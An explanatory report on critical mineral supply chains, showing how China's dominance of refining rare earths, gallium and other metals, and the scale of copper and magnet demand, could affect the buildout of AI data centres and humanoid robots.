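# Critical mineral chokepoints and the speed of AI-driven industrial expansion

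## Critical minerals and the stages of their supply

Critical minerals are minerals that matter to an economy and whose supply could plausibly fail. Most are metals, and AI equipment uses many of them. Copper carries power into and around data centres. Gallium goes into some chips, germanium into the glass of fibre-optic cables, and rare earth metals into the magnets in robot motors. China is the largest refiner of nearly all of these, often by a wide margin. Could a shortage slow the spread of AI hardware and robots? And could a government cause one on purpose, to hurt a rival or to hold back AI itself?

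American law sets three tests for calling a mineral critical, summarised in the US Geological Survey (USGS) report *Global Maps of Critical Mineral Production in 2023* (2025). The mineral must be essential to the country's economy or security, it must serve an essential function in some product, and its supply chain must be vulnerable to disruption. Rarity is not a test, so a metal that is common in the Earth's crust can still qualify if few places process it into a form factories can use.

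The answers depend heavily on how fast the expansion goes. One case is the current buildout, meaning the data centres, chips and robots that companies plan and forecasters expect through 2035. In that case, people still run most mines and building sites, and suppliers can see much of the demand coming. The other case is an automated economy, a hypothetical economy in which AI and robots do nearly all work, including mining and construction. Some forecasters think this would set off an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots and factories, and physical output doubles ever faster. A delay of a few years in opening a mine is a nuisance for the current buildout. In an automated economy, demand could double several times during the same delay, though robots might also shorten it.

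### A rare earth, from ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Most of their commercial value lies in permanent magnets, above all the neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets used in most compact, powerful electric motors. In *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy...*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) divides the route from deposit to magnet into seven steps.

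Neodymium goes through roughly these stages on its way from ore to magnet. Miners dig out the ore, and a mill crushes it and removes much of the waste rock, which leaves a concentrate. Chemical plants upgrade the concentrate, then separate it into oxides of the individual elements. Separation is the hardest step, because neighbouring rare earths behave almost alike. Most plants mix an acid solution of the metals with an organic solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than the next, and repeat this through long rows of tanks until each element comes out nearly pure. Other plants turn the oxide into metal in electrolysis cells and melt the metal with iron and boron to make an alloy. The magnet maker grinds the alloy to powder, presses it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and heats it until it fuses into a solid block.

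China's share of the rare earth magnet supply chain rises at each stage from mining to magnet making. In 2024, by the IEA's count, it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the sintered (heat-fused) magnets, up from about half of the magnets twenty years earlier. Myanmar, Australia and the United States come next in mining, and Malaysia is a distant second in refining, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Outside China, capacity is most limited in converting oxide to metal and in making magnets.

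A mine alone therefore gives a country little security. American mines produced an estimated 51,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide in concentrate in 2025, second only to China's 270,000, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a chapter of the USGS's yearly commodity summaries. Net imports still covered about two-thirds of American consumption of rare earth compounds and metals that year.

Magnet makers use two groups of rare earths, and the distinction matters for robots. Neodymium and praseodymium, often sold together as NdPr, are light rare earths. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy ones, and adding a small amount of either helps a magnet keep its strength when the motor runs hot. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, describes the heavy group as less abundant, with higher concentrations in certain clays. Prices reflect this difference in abundance. In 2025 the average price per kilogram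 was $69 for NdPr oxide, $239 for dysprosium oxide and $1,010 for terbium oxide. Several American companies were building plants to process heavy rare earths that year, but none produced sustained commercial quantities.

### Gallium, from bauxite to wafer

Gallium is mined only as a by-product. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains an average of about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda to extract alumina (aluminium oxide). Some of the gallium also dissolves, and it builds up as the refinery reuses the liquid. A refinery with the right equipment can then extract the gallium. The trade calls this product low-purity gallium, although it is already about 99.99% pure.

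China's share also rises at each step from bauxite to gallium. In 2023, China mined 21% of the world's bauxite and produced 59% of its alumina, according to USGS figures. In 2025, it produced 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, while Japan and Russia produced the rest, about 9 of some 900 tonnes (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*).

Chipmakers need the metal far purer than this. About 98% of the gallium metal that American firms used in 2019 was between 99.99999% and 99.999999% pure, according to the USGS. Firms in several countries do this second refining. One in New York refines imported low-purity metal and factory scrap, and the United States also buys gallium from Canada, Germany and Japan. Manufacturers then combine the gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make crystals and wafers, the thin discs on which they build radio chips, lasers and some power electronics. Most of the value is added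 late in the chain. American buyers spent an estimated $120 million on imported gallium arsenide wafers in 2025, compared with $15 million on imported gallium metal. But the firms that purify the metal depend on China for almost all of their newly produced gallium.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Mines have to be located at mineral deposits, which are spread over many countries, but refineries can be built anywhere ships or trains can reach. In practice, the USGS observes, refineries are built near manufacturers, because industrial regions have trained workers, infrastructure and nearby customers. The gap between mining and processing is extreme for cobalt. In 2023, China mined about 1% of the world's supply and processed 80% of it, mostly from ore mined in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It mined 8% of the world's copper and processed 44%. China also took 64% of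 the world's imports of metal ores and concentrates that year, by value.

Once a country has this lead, newcomers find it expensive to follow. Building a refinery outside the leading producing country costs from 20% to more than 150% extra, and running it costs about 50% more, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Machinery is part of the reason. For example, only one company outside China supplies equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a process that improves a magnet's performance, and it reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price. Newcomers also lack experience, so a new plant may need a long period of adjustment before its product passes a chip or magnet maker's tests. Many rare earth ores also contain thorium and uranium, and few countries have facilities to handle the radioactive waste.

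Policy has also contributed to China's lead. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, credits China's position to long-term investment with government support, both at home and in foreign mines. This is consistent with the explanation from costs, since subsidies build large plants, which are cheaper to run. It leaves open how much of the lead other governments could recover by spending money. Subsidies can cover a 50% difference in running costs, and higher prices would barely affect final buyers. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add 0.1% to the price of a car. But a refinery outside China bears the loss, because it has to compete with a cheaper Chinese product. Shortages of engineers and machine builders would take longer to fix.

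### By-product metals and price

Gallium and germanium are by-product metals, which producers recover while making something else. Germanium comes mostly from zinc ores and some coal. Higher prices usually ease a shortage by encouraging more production, but this works poorly for by-products. When gallium becomes expensive, nobody smelts more aluminium to get it, because gallium is worth so little by comparison. At the average American import price for 2025, 580 dollars a kilogram, the world's gallium output would be worth about 520 million dollars, well under 1% of the aluminium industry's yearly sales.

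The IEA states that by-product supply generally responds less to price, but does not quantify the effect. Consistent with this, *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that a Tennessee mine whose zinc concentrates also contained germanium suspended work in November 2023 and stayed shut even as the European price of germanium metal rose from an average of 1,392 dollars a kilogram in 2023 to 4,100 dollars in 2025. Higher prices can still increase supply somewhat, because a refinery that now leaves gallium in its liquor can install equipment to recover it. But that takes time, and the refinery can never recover more gallium than its ore contains.

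The supply of by-products therefore depends on the health of the industries that produce them, and copper and zinc smelters outside China are doing poorly. Miners normally pay a smelter a fee to process their concentrate. The IEA reports that the benchmark fee for copper fell to zero in 2026, after Chinese smelting expanded rapidly while concentrate was scarce. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025. If some of them close, their output of minor metals will also be lost.

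Rare earths have a milder version of the same problem. A mine cannot produce neodymium without also producing cerium and lanthanum, which sell for less than two dollars a kilogram, so sales of the magnet metals have to cover most of the operation's costs.

### Who refines what

Excluding rare earths, the top refining country for each mineral the IEA tracks held an average share of 72% in 2025, up from 70% in 2023. The IEA puts the share above 90% for gallium and graphite. The top refiner is nearly always China. The main exception is nickel, where Indonesia leads, but Chinese-owned firms control about 75% of Indonesia's nickel refining, according to BOFIT, so a country's share of refining can understate the share its firms control.

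The IEA's 2026 publications put China's share of rare earth refining at both "over 90%" and 85%, mostly because the figures are for different years. China refined 91% of magnet rare earths in 2024. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026) gives 85% for 2025, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia, and the IEA expects a further fall by 2035. The publication refers only to "rare earth refining", but BOFIT, working from the same data, gives 84% and specifies the rare earths in permanent magnets. Both IEA figures therefore appear to cover neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, not all 17 rare earths, and the 85% figure is current.

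In the table, the shares for copper, cobalt, graphite and the magnet metals are BOFIT's 2025 figures from the IEA, and the gallium share comes from Schnebele. The tungsten figure comes from the USGS and covers only mining, because processors turn tungsten ore into many products that are hard to track. Tolcin gives no share for germanium because most producers do not publish their output.

| Mineral | Use in AI hardware or robots | Top refiner | Share |
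|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Power cables, transformers, wiring, motor windings | China | 47% |
| Gallium | Radio and power chips, lasers | China | 99% (low-purity metal) |
| Germanium | Fibre-optic glass for data networks | China | No reliable figure |
| NdPr | Magnets in motors | China | 84% (all four magnet metals) |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat resistance in magnets | China | Included in the 84% |
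| Tungsten | Cutting tools, metal contacts inside chips | China | 83% of mining in 2023 |
| Graphite | Battery anodes | China | 94% (battery grade) |
| Cobalt | Some rechargeable batteries | China | 76% |

The combined 84% probably understates China's hold on dysprosium and terbium, because light rare earths make up most of the tonnage. All the terbium compounds and metals that the United States imported between 2021 and 2024 came from China, according to Johnston. Copper refining is less concentrated, at 47%, and is not clearly a chokepoint, meaning a stage of supply so concentrated that one country or firm can cut off most buyers.

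### Three meanings of "shortage"

Arguments about minerals and AI often run together three conditions that have different causes and different cures.

The ground holds enough of these minerals for present rates of use. Johnston lists rare earth reserves, meaning deposits that companies could mine profitably today, of more than 85 million tonnes of oxide, over 200 years of output at the 2025 rate. Schnebele puts the gallium in the world's bauxite at more than a million tonnes, over a thousand times a year's production. But these quantities are ample only while use grows slowly. If rare earth output doubled every year, the same reserves would last about eight years, and an automated economy would soon have to find new deposits or mine poorer ones.

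A mineral may be in short supply because there are too few mines and plants. Copper is the clearest example. The IEA expects supply from existing and announced projects to fall about 25% short of demand in 2035, because companies have not yet built the mines rather than because anyone is withholding copper. Gallium, by contrast, has spare capacity, with plants able to make about 1,700 tonnes a year and output of roughly 900.

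A government may also block exports of the material. Prices help to show when this is happening, because a general shortage makes a metal more expensive everywhere, while export controls make it more expensive abroad than in the country that produces it. In the spring of 2026, according to the IEA, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much.

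A refusal to export does the most harm where buyers lack working plants of their own, and capacity figures can overstate what those plants are ready to produce. Schnebele estimates gallium capacity outside China at about 120 tonnes a year, more than ten times what was produced there in 2025. But the estimate includes Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, which stopped production between 2013 and 2016, and Ukraine, which most likely stopped in 2022. Restarting a plant that has been idle for ten years takes much longer than lifting an export ban, which a government can do in a day.

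## How much material data centres and AI chips need

Whether a shortage would slow AI depends partly on how much of each metal data centres use. Analysts usually estimate this by multiplying the data centre capacity added in a year, in megawatts of electrical power, by the amount of the metal used per megawatt. They then compare the result with a year's world supply. For example, adding 1,000 megawatts at 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt takes 30,000 tonnes, about 0.1% of the 28 million tonnes of copper the world uses in a year.

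Estimates of how much material data centres need depend on uncertain inputs. Companies announce more capacity than they build, and the amount of copper needed per megawatt depends on the design. Analysts also have to decide whether to include the power lines and power stations that serve a data centre. Replacement adds demand that is easy to overlook. Cables can last for decades, but operators replace processors after a few years, which takes new metal even if total capacity stays the same.

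### Most of the metal is outside the servers

*Mineral demand from AI data centers* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written for the Payne Institute, a policy centre at the Colorado School of Mines, models demand for 20 materials from 2025 through 2035. It divides the demand into three layers: the electricity grid, a facility's own power and cooling equipment, and the servers. It gives separate figures for facilities that train AI models, facilities that run finished models for users, and data centres built before 2025. The figures also vary by year to reflect changes in battery and storage technologies.

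Copper makes up 82 to 83% of the total mass, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Metal Radar's *Critical mineral demand from AI data centers*, and the grid takes 64% of that copper. A data centre therefore needs nearly twice as much copper in the grid as on its own site. Mass is a poor guide to supply risk, however, because a data centre may need only a few kilograms of a metal and still not work without it. Amoah and colleagues place the main supply risk in processing particular forms of a mineral, not in raw tonnage.

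The AI processor card itself is also mostly copper. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) describes a chemical analysis of a dismantled Nvidia A100, a card released in 2020 that companies used to train many earlier AI models. The analysis found 32 elements with a total mass of about 1.5 kilograms. Copper made up 1,374 grams, nearly all of it in the heatsink, the metal block that draws heat away from the chip. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1,000 grams of copper for a whole standard server.

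The next largest amounts are of iron (46 grams), tin (20), silicon (13) and nickel (11). Iron is mostly in the circuit board, where coils that smooth the current often have iron cores. Tin is the main ingredient of solder, and nickel plating protects copper from corrosion. The chip's transistors are made of silicon, but the circuit board contains more silicon than the chip does, probably as glass fibre. The card has about half a gram of silver and 0.04 grams of gold, which electronics makers use for reliable contacts.

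Gallium, germanium and rare earths are missing from the list, although the researchers chose one of their acid treatments partly to detect gallium. Elsewhere, data centres use gallium in some power converters and in the lasers of optical links, germanium in optical fibre, and rare earths in the magnets of hard disks and cooling fans. Chip factories also use materials that do not remain in the finished chip, such as helium and cerium polishing powder. A teardown cannot detect these, so it understates what chipmaking depends on.

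It is unclear how much the composition of Nvidia's cards has changed since the A100. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates that metal depletion per Nvidia card, weighted by each metal's scarcity, stayed roughly flat from 2013 to 2025. But its model assumes that every card has the same heatsink and circuit board as the A100, and these parts account for nearly all the depletion. The flat trend therefore follows from this assumption and is not evidence about newer cards.

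### Why forecasts differ

The IEA estimated in 2025 that the growth of data centres would require material in 2030 equal to 2% of total 2024 demand for copper and silicon, 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives the gallium figure as up to 10% of current supply. Data centres don't need much gallium, but their share is high because the world produces so little of it.

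Other forecasters give very different numbers for copper. The figures for Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, and Sprott, an asset manager, come from Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch*. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) has the highest annual forecast. Several large copper miners, commodity traders and Google supported that study. Miners benefit when investors expect scarcity, though S&P Global describes the analysis as independent.

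| Forecaster | Copper (million tonnes) | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 0.5 | In 2030 | Growth in data centre capacity |
| Sprott | 1.1 | Per year by 2030 | Data centres |
| S&P Global | 1.8 | In 2030 | Facilities, plus a share of grids and power generation |
| Wood Mackenzie | 0.7 | Total to 2030 | Facilities only |
| Wood Mackenzie | Up to 5 | Total to 2030 | Grid lines that serve data centres |

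Some of the disagreement disappears when the figures are put on the same basis. Wood Mackenzie's two totals add up to as much as 5.7 million tonnes over five years, or about 1.1 million a year, which matches S&P Global's figure for 2025. But the firms' underlying assumptions differ. At the 25 to 30 tonnes per megawatt that some analysts assume for AI sites, Wood Mackenzie's 700,000 tonnes for facilities would equip only about 25 gigawatts, which S&P Global expects builders to add in roughly one year. Either Wood Mackenzie expects far less construction or it counts far less copper in each building. Peter Schmitz, its director of copper research, did warn that much of the announced investment may never lead to construction.

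Estimates differ even more over the grid. Of the 2.5 million tonnes of copper that S&P Global forecasts for 2040, about 0.5 million goes into power lines and the same amount into renewable generation. Power lines take about 20% of the total, compared with 64% for the grid in the Payne model and up to 88% in Wood Mackenzie's numbers. S&P Global notes that most data centres connect directly to high-voltage lines, which use more aluminium than copper, but it still assigns them a proportional share of the wider grid because they use so much of its power. A new substation may also serve homes and factories, so no measurement can determine how much of its copper to attribute to AI.

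Copper use also varies by design. S&P Global's figures range from 21 tonnes per megawatt for cryptocurrency sites to 39 for AI training centres, or 47 in China, where operators install more backup equipment. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has suggested as much as 66 tonnes over a facility's lifetime, including refits. Newer designs may need less. Replacing copper cables between racks with optical fibre would save 4 or 5 tonnes per megawatt. Nvidia also proposes to distribute power at 800 volts, which would let the same wire carry 157% more power, according to Andy Home's June 2026 Reuters column, *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*.

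The pace of construction is the hardest input to predict. Marex's *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), which the commodities broker produced with Oxford's Smith School, describes a growing gap between the capacity companies announce and what they can deliver. Home notes that developers can build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, but that American projects between 2018 and 2023 waited an average of four years for a grid connection. Spending plans, however, suggest rapid expansion. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 75% more in 2026. If that money produces working data centres on schedule, mineral demand will exceed the IEA's 2025 estimate.

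AI accounts for a small part of the growth in copper demand, even in S&P Global's high forecast. The firm expects world demand to rise by 14 million tonnes between 2025 and 2040, with data centres accounting for 1.4 million of that. The copper shortfall that analysts expect in the 2030s would exist even without AI.

### The copper and gallium in one gigawatt

A very large AI campus has a capacity of about one gigawatt. At S&P Global's figure of 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, it contains 39,000 tonnes, or 0.14% of the world's yearly use. Little of this copper is in the processors. If each A100 accounted for about a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, the campus would hold a million cards containing about 1,400 tonnes of copper, less than 4% of the total.

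Applying the IEA's 10% estimate to the roughly 900 tonnes of gallium produced in 2025 gives 90 tonnes. Spread over the 28 gigawatts that S&P Global expects builders to add in 2030, that is about 3.2 tonnes per gigawatt. This figure is rough because it combines the IEA's estimate with S&P Global's construction forecast, and the true amount could be well below 3 tonnes because the IEA's 10% is an upper figure.

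The table scales up demand for both metals while holding world supply at its 2025 level. It counts every new data centre as an AI training centre, which slightly overstates copper demand, and it excludes the grid. The last row shows a hypothetical pace ten times that of 2025, which is closer to what an automated economy might attempt.

| Capacity added in a year | Copper (tonnes) | Share of world use | Gallium (tonnes) | Share of world output |
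|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 39,000 | 0.14% | 3.2 | 0.4% |
| 20 gigawatts (2025) | 780,000 | 2.8% | 64 | 7% |
| 28 gigawatts (forecast for 2030) | 1.1 million | 3.9% | 90 | 10% |
| 200 gigawatts (hypothetical) | 7.8 million | 28% | 640 | 71% |

The current buildout does not bring copper or gallium near a physical limit. If it were ten times faster, copper would be harder to supply than gallium, because idle gallium plants, most of them in China, could cover the extra demand, while copper miners have no comparable reserve of idle mines.

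### Can data centres outbid other buyers?

Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* argues that mineral supply will not slow the growth of data centres. The consultancy assumed that world data-centre capacity would double to 240 gigawatts by 2030 and estimated the critical minerals in the computing hardware. For nearly every mineral, the amount was 10% or less of annual world production. A gigawatt of data centres needs about 30 tonnes of silicon, while a gigawatt of solar panels needs 5,500. Lux expects local opposition and slow grid connections to cause more delay than mineral supply, and thinks data centres can outcompete solar panels, electric cars and hydrogen plants for materials.

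Lux left out electrical equipment, which accounts for most of the material in the Payne model. The silicon estimates show how much the choice of what to count matters. At Lux's figure of 30 tonnes per gigawatt, the 28 gigawatts forecast for 2030 would need 840 tonnes, but the IEA's estimate for that year is 75,000 tonnes. Differences in the pace of construction cannot explain a gap that wide. Lux probably counts only the silicon inside chips, while the IEA may also count silicon used in other equipment or lost in manufacturing.

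Copper and gallium make up a small share of a data centre's cost, which supports the claim that data centres can outbid other buyers. At an assumed price of $12,000 a tonne, the copper in a gigawatt of capacity costs about $470 million. Dividing the five technology companies' $400 billion by the 20 gigawatts added worldwide in 2025 gives a rough cost of $20 billion per gigawatt, including processors. Copper is a little over 2% of that, so doubling its price would raise the project's cost by about 2%. Copper's share is larger if processors are excluded. S&P Global values a typical two-gigawatt data centre at $10 billion, which seems too low to include processors, and copper would be about 9% of that. At the 2025 American import price, the gallium in a gigawatt would cost under $2 million, or about 0.01% of the project's cost including processors.

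Few other buyers can absorb such price increases so easily. Builders also have little reason to switch to cheaper metals where space is tight. Aluminium conducts only 60% as well as copper, so it needs thicker cables, which block airflow in crowded server halls.

Outbidding other buyers passes the shortage to them without creating more metal. Charles Cooper of Wood Mackenzie said the largest data centre companies were already outbidding grid suppliers for transformers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout pushes copper toward shortages, analysts warn*. This can hurt the data centre companies too, because a utility without transformers cannot connect new data centres. Outbidding also works only while data centres are a small part of the market. A buyer who needs 3% of the world's copper can draw it away from construction firms and carmakers, but one who needs 28% would have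 to displace much of the industry that makes its own cables, generators and cooling equipment.

Spending more also doesn't help when nobody can sell the particular form of a mineral that a factory needs. Home thinks gallium and germanium are more likely bottlenecks than copper, because Chinese export restrictions have left Western supplies very tight and technology companies must compete for them with the Pentagon and a planned European stockpile. A gigawatt of data centres needs only 3.2 tonnes of gallium, but only about 9 tonnes of new gallium were made outside China in 2025. That is enough for just under three gigawatts, even if every other user went without.

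The same difficulty can arise with a data centre's power supply. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) reports that developers who cannot get a grid connection are rushing to buy gas turbines to generate their own power. Turbine makers protect the hottest blades with ceramic coatings that contain yttrium, a rare earth for which the United States relies on China. A developer can pay extra for an earlier place in the queue for turbines, but that does not give the manufacturer more yttrium.

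High prices could bring in new supply, though not quickly. A builder could pay a hundred times the 2025 price for gallium and add only about 1% to the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity. At that price, many alumina refineries outside China could extract the metal at a profit.

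## How much rare earth metal a robot industry would need

Data centres use rare earths mainly in disk drives and cooling fans, but a humanoid robot needs them in nearly every joint. Tesla's Optimus robot has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. An actuator combines a motor with gears or a screw to move a joint, and most such motors contain neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets. The amount of rare earth metal a robot needs depends on how large these magnets are and how hot they get.

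### Why joints need strong magnets that tolerate heat

An electric motor turns because the current in its coils pushes against a magnetic field. With a stronger magnet, a motor of the same size produces more torque, or turning force. This matters more in a robot than in a factory machine, because the robot's shoulder has to lift the motors in its elbow and wrist. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* rates ferrite, a cheap iron-based ceramic, at about a tenth of the magnetic strength of the rare earth magnet material neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB).

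NdFeB magnets are vulnerable to heat. A robot joint holding a heavy load draws a large current even when it is still, which warms the coils and then the magnet. A warm magnet resists demagnetisation less well, so the field from the coils can weaken it permanently. Replacing some of the neodymium and praseodymium with dysprosium or terbium restores that resistance but makes the magnet slightly weaker. One gram of terbium has the same effect as about 2.5 grams of dysprosium, but terbium costs more than four times as much per gram, so manufacturers keep it for motors that need both high torque and heat resistance.

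### The metal in one robot

In 2026, Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimated the rare earth content of a humanoid robot. Published estimates put the magnets in one robot at 2 to 4.5 kilograms. Manufacturers grade NdFeB magnets by heat resistance, from N (the lowest) through M, H, SH, UH and EH to AH. Robot makers don't disclose which grades they use, so Alden assumes an even split between H, which tolerates 120°C, and SH, which tolerates 150°C. The evidence for this is that robot joint motors from the manufacturer Kollmorgen allow the coils to reach 155°C, and the magnets stay cooler than the coils.

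According to a 2022 US Department of Energy report, a kilogram of H-grade magnet contains 28 grams of dysprosium and 272 grams of NdPr, and a kilogram of SH-grade contains 42 and 258. But many manufacturers now use grain boundary diffusion, which concentrates the heavy rare earth at the edges of the magnet's crystal grains, where it is most effective. Alden assumes that this halves the dysprosium and that NdPr replaces what is removed. The average kilogram then contains 17.5 grams of dysprosium and 282.5 grams of NdPr.

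A robot with 2 kilograms of magnets therefore needs 35 grams of dysprosium and 0.57 kilograms of NdPr, and one with 4.5 kilograms needs 79 grams and 1.3 kilograms. At the midpoint of 3.25 kilograms of magnets, a robot needs 57 grams of dysprosium and 0.92 kilograms of NdPr.

At average 2025 prices, the rare earth oxides for a midpoint robot cost about $90, while McKinsey estimates that a humanoid's parts cost $30,000 to $150,000. A tenfold rise in rare earth prices would add less than 3% to even the lowest parts cost in that range.

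### From 16,000 robots to 100 million

The world built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. For 2035, Alden cites a Goldman Sachs base case of 1.4 million a year and a Bank of America Institute projection of 10 million. Goldman has since raised its forecast to about 6.5 million, according to *China's Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (China Money Network, 2026), an article that promotes a rare earth company.

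The table compares the midpoint robot's needs with 2024 supply. Alden uses IEA figures for that supply, which was about 87,000 tonnes of NdPr, 2,700 of dysprosium and 800 of terbium. Counting each tonne of terbium as 2.5 tonnes of dysprosium gives a combined 4,700 tonnes of "dysprosium-equivalent". The last row is a hypothetical case for an automated economy.

| Humanoids built in a year | NdPr (tonnes) | Share of 2024 supply | Dysprosium-equivalent (tonnes) | Share of 2024 supply |
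|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 1,300 | 1.5% | 80 | 1.7% |
| 6.5 million | 6,000 | 7% | 370 | 8% |
| 10 million | 9,200 | 11% | 570 | 12% |
| 100 million | 92,000 | 106% | 5,700 | 121% |

If robot makers could buy the whole world supply, there would be enough heavy rare earths for about 83 million robots a year and enough NdPr for about 95 million. The gap is too small to say with confidence which would run short first. Alden estimates that moving the average magnet up or down one grade changes the need for heavy rare earths by up to 50%. A 50% increase would lower the heavy rare earth limit to about 55 million robots a year, while a 50% decrease would raise it to about 165 million and make NdPr the limit. Better diffusion would also reduce the need for heavy rare earths. IDTechEx's *How Technology Innovations are Driving Rare Earth Magnet Market Growth* reports that diffusion can cut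 a magnet's heavy rare earth content by over 70%, which would bring a midpoint robot down to about 34 grams.

Outside China, the heavy rare earths would run short first. Lynas and MP Materials, the two main Western producers, refine about 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year, enough for 8.5 million robots if no other industry took any. Those robots would also need about 480 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent, a tenth of the world total, and Alden describes the present output of refineries outside China as negligible. China also requires export licences for dysprosium and terbium but not for refined NdPr.

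Robot makers outside China can still buy finished magnets from China as long as it allows the exports. China exported 57,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025, according to the IEA. That is enough for about 17.5 million humanoids, though carmakers and other manufacturers bought those magnets.

### Electric cars already use more dysprosium

Electric cars use as much heavy rare earth each year as 26 million humanoid robots would. An average electric car has only 1.4 kilograms of NdFeB magnets, less than half as much as a midpoint robot, but its motor runs hotter and usually needs EH- or AH-grade magnets. According to Alden, these contain 4.25 to 5.5% heavy rare earth, compared with 1.75% for the robot's magnets. One car therefore needs about as much heavy rare earth as 1.2 robots. The 21 million electric cars sold in 2025 used about 1,470 tonnes of dysprosium-equivalent, or 31% of world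 supply.

The mass of magnets in a car is the weakest input here. Alden's figures imply about 1.6 kilograms per magnet motor. *EV Motor Supply Chains Shift Away From Rare Earth Reliance* (Shiraguppi, 2025) gives 1 to 3 kilograms, and the IEA gives 2 to 4. Alden's lower figure looks more plausible because it implies that electric cars use about 10% of all magnet rare earths, close to the IEA's own estimate of 9%. If cars contained more, the equivalent number of robots would be higher than 26 million.

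The growth of electric cars shows that rare earth supply can keep up with a new industry of this size. Electric car sales rose from 300,000 in 2014 to over 17 million in 2024, and the IEA finds that rare earth supply outpaced demand over the decade. Ten million robots a year by 2035 would need somewhat more neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) than electric cars use now, but less than half as much heavy rare earth. However, China and Myanmar mine about 83% of the heavy magnet metals, so the growth of electric cars is little evidence of how quickly other countries could expand production.

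Alden argues that a robot boom would shift demand away from heavy rare earths and towards the light ones that Western companies already refine. Robot magnets do contain proportionally less of the heavy metals than car magnets, with about 6 grams of dysprosium-equivalent for every 100 grams of NdPr, compared with roughly 19 grams in cars. But world supply contains only a little over 5 grams for every 100, so robots would still need a slightly higher proportion of heavy metals than producers now supply.

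Carmakers would also be hard to outbid. At average 2025 prices, the rare earth oxides in an average electric car's magnets cost about $50, so tripling those prices would add only about $100 per car. If robot makers and carmakers were both short of dysprosium, its price could rise a lot before either bought much less.

### Ten billion robots

Elon Musk has predicted 10 billion humanoids by 2040. Ryan Castilloux of Adamas Intelligence, a firm that studies rare earth markets, told S&P Global (2026) that this would take "more than 100 times current global production" of NdFeB magnets. The magnet rare earths supplied in 2024 could make at most about 300,000 tonnes of magnets. At the midpoint of 3.25 kg per robot, 10 billion robots would contain 32.5 million tonnes, which is over 100 times as much and consistent with his estimate.

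But this compares a total stock of robots with a single year of magnet production. To meet Musk's forecast over ten years, manufacturers would have to build about a billion robots a year, which would take roughly 11 times current annual magnet output. If the robots lasted ten years, manufacturers would then have to keep building a billion a year to replace them, although they could recycle the old magnets.

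An expansion of that size would also use up much of the known ore. The robots would contain 9.2 million tonnes of NdPr. That is about an eighth of the world's reserves of all 17 rare earths combined, and NdPr makes up only a fraction of those reserves.

Morgan Stanley forecasts a much smaller total stock of just over a billion humanoids by mid-century. Building them evenly over 25 years would take about 37,000 tonnes of NdPr a year, or 42% of 2024 supply. By comparison, the IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths from all uses to grow by over 90% by 2050 under current policies, with robotics and automation contributing more after 2030.

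### Motors that need less rare earth

Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but a ferrite motor has to be about 30% heavier than a rare earth motor to produce the same torque, and is usually bulkier. Alden thinks ferrite could work in most joints but not easily in the hands, where there is little room. Hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so using ferrite elsewhere could save most of the rare earth metal. The IEA, however, considers ferrite inefficient for compact motors. The 30% figure is also for a single motor, and in a limb the extra weight accumulates because each joint has to move the heavier motors beyond it.

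Other motors use no permanent magnets and create the whole magnetic field with electric current. Any motor needs current to hold up a load, but a magnet-free motor needs more because it also has to maintain the field. In a robot that stands holding a box, the extra current drains the battery and heats the joint. Car motors rarely have to hold a load in place, so magnet-free designs suit cars better. If carmakers adopted them widely, more dysprosium and NdPr would be left for robot makers. Shiraguppi reports that IDTechEx, a market research firm, expects many carmakers outside China to adopt rare-earth-free motors by 2036.

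Higher gear ratios reduce the amount of magnet a robot needs but don't eliminate it. A gearbox trades speed for torque, so a joint with more gearing can use a smaller motor. Western humanoids tend to have high-ratio strain-wave gearboxes and contain close to 2 kilograms of magnets, while Chinese ones tend to have large motors with little gearing and contain closer to 4.5 kilograms. Alden attributes the difference to the low price of magnets in China. High ratios require precision gearboxes, which add cost and are in short supply.

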